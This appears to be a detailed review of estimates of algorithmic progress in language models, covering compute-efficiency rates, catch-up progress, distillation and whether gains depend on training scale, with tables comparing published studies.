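- Taking the slope from all models together gives 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for those with the best methods. Both are probably too low, since later models had more compute and better methods, and this slope gives compute the credit for both.
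- Regressing capability on compute and release date at the same time gives 20× (7× to 40×).
- Comparing models of similar capability directly gives a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a measure closer to useful work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, records how long software tasks take people and defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year.

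Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the time horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454. At that exponent, a 3.3-fold longer horizon takes about 14 times more effective compute. If actual training compute grew about 4× a year, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5. (These are round numbers, but the full calculation also gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.)

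This estimate has the advantage of including gains from post-training, because METR tests finished models. The exponent is the weak part because it comes from only two model families, and the researchers had to infer Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores.

### Gains after pretraining

Estimates based on text prediction leave out post-training entirely. Estimates based on benchmarks or time horizons include some of its benefits, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining.

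Anson Ho, first author of both language-model papers, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and found only three estimates specific to post-training. Davidson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that individual techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Another estimate put the equivalent gain for early reasoning models at about 10×. The only yearly rate, 3×, is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes this estimate as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

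The other two are one-time gains, and turning them into a rate requires knowing how often such techniques appear. A 10× technique every year would multiply the pretraining rate by ten, while one every five years would multiply it by only about 1.6. The gains also may not multiply, since two techniques can fix the same weakness in a model.

### Why the intervals are so wide

Each model in these datasets needs a release date, a measure of capability and a figure for training compute. The date is easy to find, but companies often keep the compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. Errors in these estimates distort the yearly rate most when the models being compared were released close together. For example, if the estimate for a new model is three times too high, a true gain of 6× over a model from a year earlier looks like 2×. The same error changes the yearly rate by a factor of only about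 1.25 when the earlier model is five years older.

Comparisons over long periods would therefore be much better, but few benchmarks last long enough, because models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a few years, sometimes within months. The three texts in the 2024 study covered eleven years, though with little data before 2017. The ECI covers a longer period than most single benchmarks, but it describes very different models with one number.

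Training models to do well on benchmarks seems to be a smaller problem, at least in the data up to 2025. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks that leading companies publish with their scores on benchmarks the companies don't publish. The models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. At a slope of 0.168, this difference corresponds to about twice the training compute, and it would be a one-time exaggeration unless it grew from year to year.

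Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate, and more data wouldn't necessarily fix this. The models of 2023 had far larger training runs than those of 2015, and also better algorithms and cleaner data. Nobody trained a 2015 model with the compute of 2023 to see how good it would get. Statistical estimates of how much each factor contributed have to rely on the few cases where compute and date didn't rise together, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions made about those cases.

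### Are all laboratories equally good?

One such assumption, built into the formula from the 2024 study, is that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date, whether they are leading companies or university groups. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe and can distort the result.

Two companies might release equally good models in the same month, one with excellent methods and little training text, the other with weaker methods and ten times as much text. A regression that assumes their methods are equal would estimate that text has little effect on performance. The growth in training text then can't explain why models improved over the years, so the regression attributes the improvement to the date and overstates the progress in methods.

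The regression can also understate progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most text, it overstates the effect of text and so leaves too little of the improvement to methods. Whitfill sees plausible arguments for error in either direction. In his simulations, true growth was 45% a year, but estimated growth was 93% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and its amount of text was −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. These estimates depend on how much he let laboratories differ, and he warns against taking their exact size seriously.

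The ninefold figure comes from a separate comparison with controlled experiments, in which researchers train many models with the same methods and vary only the size of the model and the amount of text. Differences between laboratories therefore can't affect the results. Such experiments give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. The rate for text was 0.036 / β, so the larger β would divide this exponent by nine, from 0.90 to 0.10 a year. The requirement would then fall 1.1× a year instead of 2.5×, and would take seven years to halve instead of nine months. At that rate, algorithmic progress would barely weaken the compute barrier.

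In his 2026 review, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but there are reasons to doubt that the error is that large. Whitfill describes the calculation as a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch in 2024 and attributed it to the size of their models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where their curve and the experimental curves have fairly similar slopes. They also restored E to the formula, which hardly changed the exponents.

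The 2025 estimates are better evidence. Both estimate the effect of compute within model families, where the methods stay the same, so differences between laboratories can't distort it. They still give 6× and 3.5×. Whitfill and his colleagues released the second a few months after his note.

The *Rosetta Stone* data allows a rough check of the size of the bias. The regression on compute and date, which has the weakness Whitfill describes, gives 20× a year, while the slope from within model families gives 6×. The natural logarithms of these rates are 3.0 and 1.8, so the regression does seem to overstate logarithmic progress, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of nine. The check is far from perfect, since the 6× estimate follows only the most capable models and is based on twelve Llama models.

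Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers randomly assign the methods or the compute. Whitfill also suggests looking for cases where something changed a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its methods. Experiments could settle much of this, though large runs are expensive and small ones may miss gains that depend on scale.

### Best guesses in 2026

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This includes compute used in post-training. Ho reached the figure by judgment and says it might be different on another day.

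He gives several reasons for believing that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least several-fold a year, despite all the problems. Different methods lead to similar rates, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The rates for image recognition are also similar. People inside the companies, who can see the real training compute, give similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025. Individual cases, such as the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, also support this.

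The agreement between methods is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share researchers and data. Ho and Besiroglu each worked on two of the main estimates. Both estimates from 2025 rely on Llama 3.1 for part of their slope and use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so if those figures are wrong, both estimates will be too. The comparison with GPT-3 gives 2× to 5× and avoids the problem of unequal laboratories, because OpenAI trained all the models in it.

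In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimates a rate of about 6.3× a year, a little lower than Ho's. He finds roughly 2.5× to 3.5× for perplexity, MMLU and a set of difficult science questions, but more than 10× for mathematics and programming, which developers have worked especially hard on. A single rate for "capability" may therefore be too low for programming and too high for general knowledge. Tracking the model that uses the least compute at each capability level, as MIRI does to get 60×, gives even higher estimates.

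*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), the newest paper on the subject, doesn't change the estimates much. It pools earlier results instead of measuring the rate again. These results include the halving times for images and text, and a rate of roughly 3× a year based on the prices of running open models. The paper gives a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× for that rate.

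The training compute of leading language models has been growing 5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, and larger training runs contribute more of that growth than better methods. At Ho's 10×, effective compute grows 50× a year and better methods contribute more. The present evidence doesn't rule out either rate, and a rate below 2× is also possible. Overstating the exponent by a factor of 1.8 would turn a true 2× into 3.5×, and a factor of 2.6 would turn it into 6×. Both factors are far smaller than Whitfill's factor of nine.

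| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Halving time | Interval for the yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy of image classifiers | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4× to 10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
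| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Lifland | Judgment from several measures | 6.3× | 4.5 months | None given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgment, including post-training | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 50× (80%) |

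## The falling cost of matching an existing model

The first developer to reach a capability has to work out how, and can't be sure in advance that any amount of compute it can afford will be enough. Later developers know it can be done, and they can read papers about the methods that worked, study openly published models, and often train on answers from the model they want to match. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had.

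For retraining, the rate of catch-up progress is usually the one that matters. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, a government will want to know how soon a smaller group could build one like it, and that group will use whatever help exists by then. Catch-up progress is also easier to observe than progress at the frontier, because it can be estimated by comparing models that exist. Estimating frontier progress requires working out how much compute old methods would have needed to reach a new level of ability, and nobody carried out those training runs.

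The catch-up rate can be higher or lower than the rate of progress at the frontier. Help from earlier models makes catching up faster. But if extra compute adds little at the frontier, old methods might have needed an enormous amount of it to reach the newest level. In that case, better methods save the leaders more compute than catch-up rates suggest.

### Records at each level of capability

Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress in the December 2025 study for MIRI that gave the figure of 60× a year. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He then went through these steps:

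1. Choose a score, such as 30, and find the first model that reached it.
2. Go forward in time and keep every model that also scored at least 30 but used less training compute than any before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the yearly fall in orders of magnitude.
4. Do the same for every multiple of five from 5 to 65.
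5. Combine the slopes.

| Score of at least | Models with record-low compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Fall per year | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
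| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 6× | 0 |

The score of 65 had only one record, so it has no line. The median of the twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. He chose the weights by judgment and gave zero weight to the levels with only two records.

Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from one row, the score of 45. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25×. Taking earlier research into account, Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, rather than adopting either average.

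He also checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the index. It took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10^24 for the older model, an 11-fold reduction that is equivalent to roughly 45× a year. One pair can't establish a rate, but both models come from the same company and their compute is easy to calculate from published figures, so the comparison doesn't rely on guesses about a competitor's undisclosed compute.

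### A similar check with wider bands

Ho and colleagues had done nearly the same thing in an appendix to their *Rosetta Stone* paper. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line in each band that had at least three successive records for low compute. In the ten bands that qualified, the compute needed fell by 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400× a year, with a median of 10×.

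The two highest values come from bands that overlap by two thirds, so they may well reflect the same few models. The bands are also too wide. At the paper's average slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 capability units corresponds to 6 times as much training compute. A model near the bottom of a band can therefore beat the record set by one near the top without using a better method.

Scher's version avoids some of this by requiring every later model to reach the same minimum score. But a row's first model may score far above that minimum. GPT-4 scored 21.5. Because the data contains few earlier models, it is also the starting point for the minimum scores of 5, 10 and 15, so a later model that scores 6 counts as having caught up with GPT-4. This is one reason to give the easiest levels less weight, as Scher did.

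Ho and colleagues also measured how quickly the best models improved at roughly constant training compute, grouping models within a factor of √2 of a reference amount. The median improvement was 0.4 capability units a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. Dividing the median by the same slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives e^(0.4/0.168), or about 11× a year, close to the 10× from the bands.

They still put more trust in their main estimate of 6×. Scher objects that its slope comes from only twelve Llama models, while the direct comparison uses more. That's true, but a larger dataset doesn't help much if each line still goes through only a handful of models.

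### Do a few inefficient models drive the result?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that Scher's result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can easily match a model trained that way with less compute, even if it isn't especially efficient itself. Shah suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

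Scher answered by removing models one at a time and recalculating each line, adding any models that became record holders as a result. Llama 3.1 405B sets the starting point only for the line at a score of 25, and it wasn't the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude (about 3,000×) a year. Neither model affects the lines at 30, 35 and 40, which fell by 16× to 26× a year.

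He then left both models out of the whole analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the change in the mean was quite large for two models. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

Models missing from the data may matter as much. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute, but o1 could have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, Grok 3 would never have set a record, and the line at 45 would be less steep. Shah thought missing models would more often make the estimate too low, since a missing model could also have set a later record.

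### Rates that can't be right

The line for a score of 45 shows the compute needed falling at a rate of 30,000× a year. That rate is not believable, because the line treats a difference between two companies as a change over time. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later. Epoch AI estimates that Claude reached the same level with much less compute. Anthropic already had better methods when Grok 3 came out, so the improvement didn't all happen in that week.

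Ho and colleagues give an even more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell 5-fold every month, it would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites this figure and Scher's 30,000× as reasons to trust such lines less, even when one ignores the outliers and uses the median.

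The way Scher selects models also pushes the estimate up. The analysis includes only models that set a new record for low compute, so a model with underestimated compute is more likely to end up on a line. An early version gave about 200× a year because of a few such errors, including the figures for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the clear mistakes, but ordinary noise has the same effect. And since each record is lower than the last, every line must show compute requirements falling.

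The choice of data makes a large difference as well:

| Models included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with confident compute estimates | 13× | 47× |
| Confident and likely estimates (main result) | 16× | 57× |
| Main result without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 16× | 44× |
| All models, including speculative estimates | 70× | 55× |

Bad data can distort the median too. When Scher added the speculative estimates, including the one for Grok 4, several high levels gave impossible rates, the largest above 10^16× a year. They had no weight in the mean, but they raised the median from 16× to 70×.

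Scher replied that he doesn't trust the exact number either. He had previously believed the rate was about 3×, a figure from research on pretraining alone, and most of his results were well above it. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress but still considered Scher's figures too high, because newer models are trained more heavily for benchmarks, have more leaked test questions in their training data, and are more likely to reason before answering.

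Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. In September 2025, the model with the least training compute at a score of 65 was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later about 1.9 × 10^23 would be enough, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, and expected even this to overstate the real improvement. A rate of 10× to 20× a year is therefore a reasonable reading of the direct evidence, and the lower half of that range seems more likely given the biases in the method.

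### Paying later for reasoning

Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. Newer models may therefore appear to need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens, while the older Qwen2.5-72B generated only 8.5 million. At market prices, running the test cost about $38 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and $3.40 for Qwen2.5-72B.

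Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because the absolute amounts are small. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Someone with a harmful purpose will care far more about whether a model can do the job than whether it costs $3 or $38. Shah replied that models were still far from causing catastrophes, so it made more sense to study the tasks people currently pay for, where the cost of each answer does matter.

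It makes sense to count training compute separately, as Scher does, when measuring the compute barrier, which limits who can obtain a capable model.

### Learning from a stronger model

*Distillation* means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one word that appeared in the text, whereas in the strict form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible word. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence with a word missing after "the beginning of a beautiful". BERT, a language model from Google, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to words such as "future" and "story". A student can learn from this one sentence that all of these words fit, which would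 otherwise take many sentences.

DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, has 66 million weights, 40% fewer than BERT's 110 million. It averaged 77.0 on nine language tasks, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that DistilBERT needed 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

That 3% seems to come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later model than its teacher, BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa's 1,024 chips for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours, but give no training time for BERT. RoBERTa was trained on more text and for longer than BERT, so DistilBERT's saving relative to BERT must have been smaller.

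DistilBERT's developers also took its starting weights from every second layer of BERT, which someone copying a closed model couldn't do. With random starting weights instead, DistilBERT's average score was 3.7 points lower, at about 92% of BERT's.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, produce its outputs and train the student. Developers and regulators usually count only the student's training. Suppose that ordinary training to some level takes 10^25 FLOP, and a developer instead uses 2 × 10^25 on a teacher, 10^23 on its outputs and 10^24 on a student that reaches the same level. The whole process takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, but counting only the student's training would suggest a 10-fold efficiency gain.

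Generating outputs to train on often takes a small share of the compute, but not always. Epoch AI estimates that producing synthetic training text for Microsoft's phi-4, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and describes this as a relatively extreme case.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested when distillation saves compute overall. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training text and the teacher's loss. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. Even with an existing teacher, the advantage disappeared above a certain amount of student training, which grew with the student's size. Using a better teacher helped only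 up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and the student's loss got worse.

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on whether the developer has to train it. If a company already sells access to a strong model, a follower can use that model as the teacher and get the 10-fold saving in the example. Scher therefore includes distilled models and argues that developers will use existing models to build new ones by default. But the saving lasts only as long as the access does. He mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If a ban closed off every strong model, a new developer would have to use the full 10^25 FLOP again, unless someone had already copied the weights or saved enough outputs.

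A measure of the compute that went into a capability is misleading if it leaves out the teacher model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) and the European Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose AI recommend counting teacher models.

Distillation doesn't seem to explain most of the measured decline, though. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their data, the estimated rate went from 6× to 5× a year. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models counted as undistilled may have been distilled, which weakens this evidence. Ho and colleagues give o3 as a possible example, distilled from GPT-4.5.

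### Why followers gain more than leaders

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach that level of capability again, but it doesn't let the developer reach a higher level with another 10^25 FLOP. However, some student models outperformed their teachers in experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, so the teacher's ability isn't a strict limit.

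Leading companies also distill their own models, mostly to get smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. But Meta had to pay for Behemoth's training first. A competitor that distills a model another company sells access to avoids that expense, so the leaders' large training runs make it cheaper for competitors to catch up.

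An outside competitor usually can't distill a closed model in the strict sense, because that requires access to the model's internals, as Quanta Magazine points out. A competitor can still ask the model many questions and train on the written answers. The answers give less information per word than a full set of probabilities would, but they can include complete solutions to hard problems.

### How much did distillation help Chinese laboratories?

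Chinese developers have caught up with American models quickly and often with less compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released it, with a combined benchmark score of 94.1 against 95.5. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, compares the two countries' best models on the ECI. The American lead, read approximately from a chart, was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158.

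Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude. SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The operators reportedly concentrated on reasoning, programming and software tool use. These are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody has independently verified them.

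The amount of text is small by pretraining standards. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 44.8 million exchanges would total 0.22 trillion tokens, or about 1% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5. Claude's answers therefore can't have replaced most of the training data, but they could have had a large effect in post-training, where a modest amount of well-chosen material can greatly improve reasoning.

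The timing also suggests that factors other than distillation mattered. The gap on the ECI was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but DeepSeek accounts for by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's figures. The activity attributed to Alibaba took place more than a year later, between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Distillation could still have been a major cause of the earlier convergence, because DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models, which Anthropic couldn't have observed.

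American officials and outside analysts disagree about how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts said this wasn't the only explanation. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that distillation accounts for only part of the catch-up. SCSP calls for stronger protection against distillation but acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains, and says that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of the two.

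tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a domestic part, from the country's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models in doing the research. They single out distillation because they think its effect is plausibly significant and that it would be relatively easy to stop. Measuring that effect would take two training runs with the same methods and compute, one with the American answers and one without, and the companies best placed to do this have little reason to publish the result.

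## Whether the gains come from algorithms, data or scale

Better methods may help some training runs more than others, which a single yearly rate doesn't capture. A better selection of training text might help a student with one server as much as it helps a large company, while a new network design might save a great deal of compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP and almost none at 10^18. Most published estimates can't distinguish these cases. Ho and colleagues write in the *Rosetta Stone* paper that compute requirements may fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this and assumed one rate for every scale.

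### Two curves with different slopes

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. The loss formula shows how this can happen. Let x be the removable part of the loss, L − E, and give the old and new methods different exponents:

- Old method: x = A / C^a
- New method: x = B / C^b, with b larger than a

Solving each line for the compute needed to reach x, and dividing, gives the efficiency gain at that loss:

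G = C_old / C_new = (A / x)^(1/a) / (B / x)^(1/b)

G is therefore proportional to (1/x)^(1/a − 1/b). If a and b are equal, the curves are parallel and the gain is the same at every x. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as x shrinks, and it is proportional to C_new^(b/a − 1), where C_new is the new method's compute.

Suppose a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, and both methods reach a removable loss of 4 with 10^15 FLOP. Each halving of the loss then takes about 1,000 times more compute with the old method and about 100 times more with the new one.

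| Removable loss | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^15 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP | 1× |
| 2 | 10^18 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10× |
| 1 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 100× |
| 0.5 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 1,000× |

The compute needed falls more slowly for modest targets than for ambitious ones. It falls by a factor of 10 for a target of 2 and by a factor of 1,000 for a target of 0.5.

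The compute saving at each target also comes only once. After everyone has switched, reaching a loss of 1 takes 10^19 FLOP until somebody finds another improvement. But the largest runs keep growing, so a researcher who compares each year's largest run with the old method will see the gain climb from 10× to 100× to 1,000×, and may mistake this for a steady supply of new ideas.

### From LSTMs to transformers

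Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025. They mainly compare two network designs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after each token. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In training, it can also process all of a passage's tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

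They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on web text. They tuned the learning rate for each, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and then fitted a power law to the best results. The transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needed 26 times as much.

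A revised version of the paper puts the two gains at 7.9× and 29×, with exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The researchers take 1.9 as the irreducible loss, so going from 5.3 to 4.4 means cutting the reducible part from 3.4 to 2.5. That requires (3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times, more compute for the LSTM and about 27 times more for the transformer. By this derivation the gap should widen by a factor of 3.6, which is close to the actual 3.7.

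The first version extends the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and estimates a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. That much compute matches the 2025 value of a long-run trend for notable models, though the largest runs were much bigger. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 846, and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes a factor of nearly 10. Because gains multiply, their shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total.

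Everything else they tested made little difference. A newer way of telling the network where each word stands reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, a newer activation function (a simple formula applied inside the network) by 1.2, and different learning rate schedules by less than 1.05. Even these figures overstate the gains. When the researchers undid four changes made since 2017 one at a time, the separate efficiency losses multiplied to about 3.5×, but undoing all four together made training only 1.3× less efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T.

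So there is little progress at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their 6.3× by estimates from other research of 2× for the mixture-of-experts design, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is 60×, compared with the 22,000× that the 2024 study of text prediction implies.

### Spending the same compute on more text

The change worth nearly 10× corrected a mistake. A developer can spend the same training compute on a large model that sees little text or a smaller one that sees more. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with around 20 tokens per weight, and demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla.

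GPT-3 shows how large the error was. It has 175 billion weights, and training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for roughly 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, the same compute would train a model with 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

OpenAI's rule came from small models, where it worked about as well as the later one. The two rules' recommendations diverge as compute grows, so following OpenAI's wastes a larger share of the compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 3.7× from switching to the later rule at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, switching made almost no difference.

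### Six orders of magnitude

The 21,400× figure is mostly extrapolation. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate assumes the curve holds for another six orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows by a factor of about 1,300 between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP. Raising the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.070 would reduce that factor to about 430. The revision lowered the estimated total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, and the researchers' sensitivity analysis ranges from 485× to 35,860×.

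The slope of the LSTM curve also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues set up the LSTMs. People commonly trained LSTMs with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Turning it off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, an improvement that would otherwise take about eight times as much compute on the fitted curve. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs and admit that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern redesign, reaches a lower loss than a transformer with the same compute. The huge gain is therefore relative to the LSTMs people had before 2018, and doesn't show that every network of that type scales badly.

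*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check in the middle of the range by revisiting the translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. One transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as a system that took 23 times more (7.7 × 10^19). A larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 and came close to a system that took 52 times more (1.2 × 10^21). Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 91× for 2017, or 77× after the revision. Both figures are somewhat high but roughly the right size, which makes the first few orders of magnitude of the extrapolation more believable. However, the system that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP was an ensemble of several separately trained networks, which makes the transformer's gain look larger. No similar check exists for 10^23 FLOP, because nobody has trained an old-style LSTM that large.

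In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho finds the scale explanation fairly convincing but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. He got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the team had little compute.

### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

The transformer may be a special case among algorithmic improvements. Sanderson and colleagues sort these improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They put the transformer in the first group, along with mixture of experts and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. The second group includes newer position encodings and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

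They then tested several of these methods on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open program for training language models. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and roughly broke even on the larger. The larger model was expected to benefit more, but the test did not show the large gains these methods are supposed to bring at scale.

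FlashAttention, one of the compute-independent methods, shouldn't count here. It rearranges how a chip reads and writes its memory, which saves time and energy and so lowers the cost of renting chips for a training run, but the run still takes the same number of operations (FLOP).

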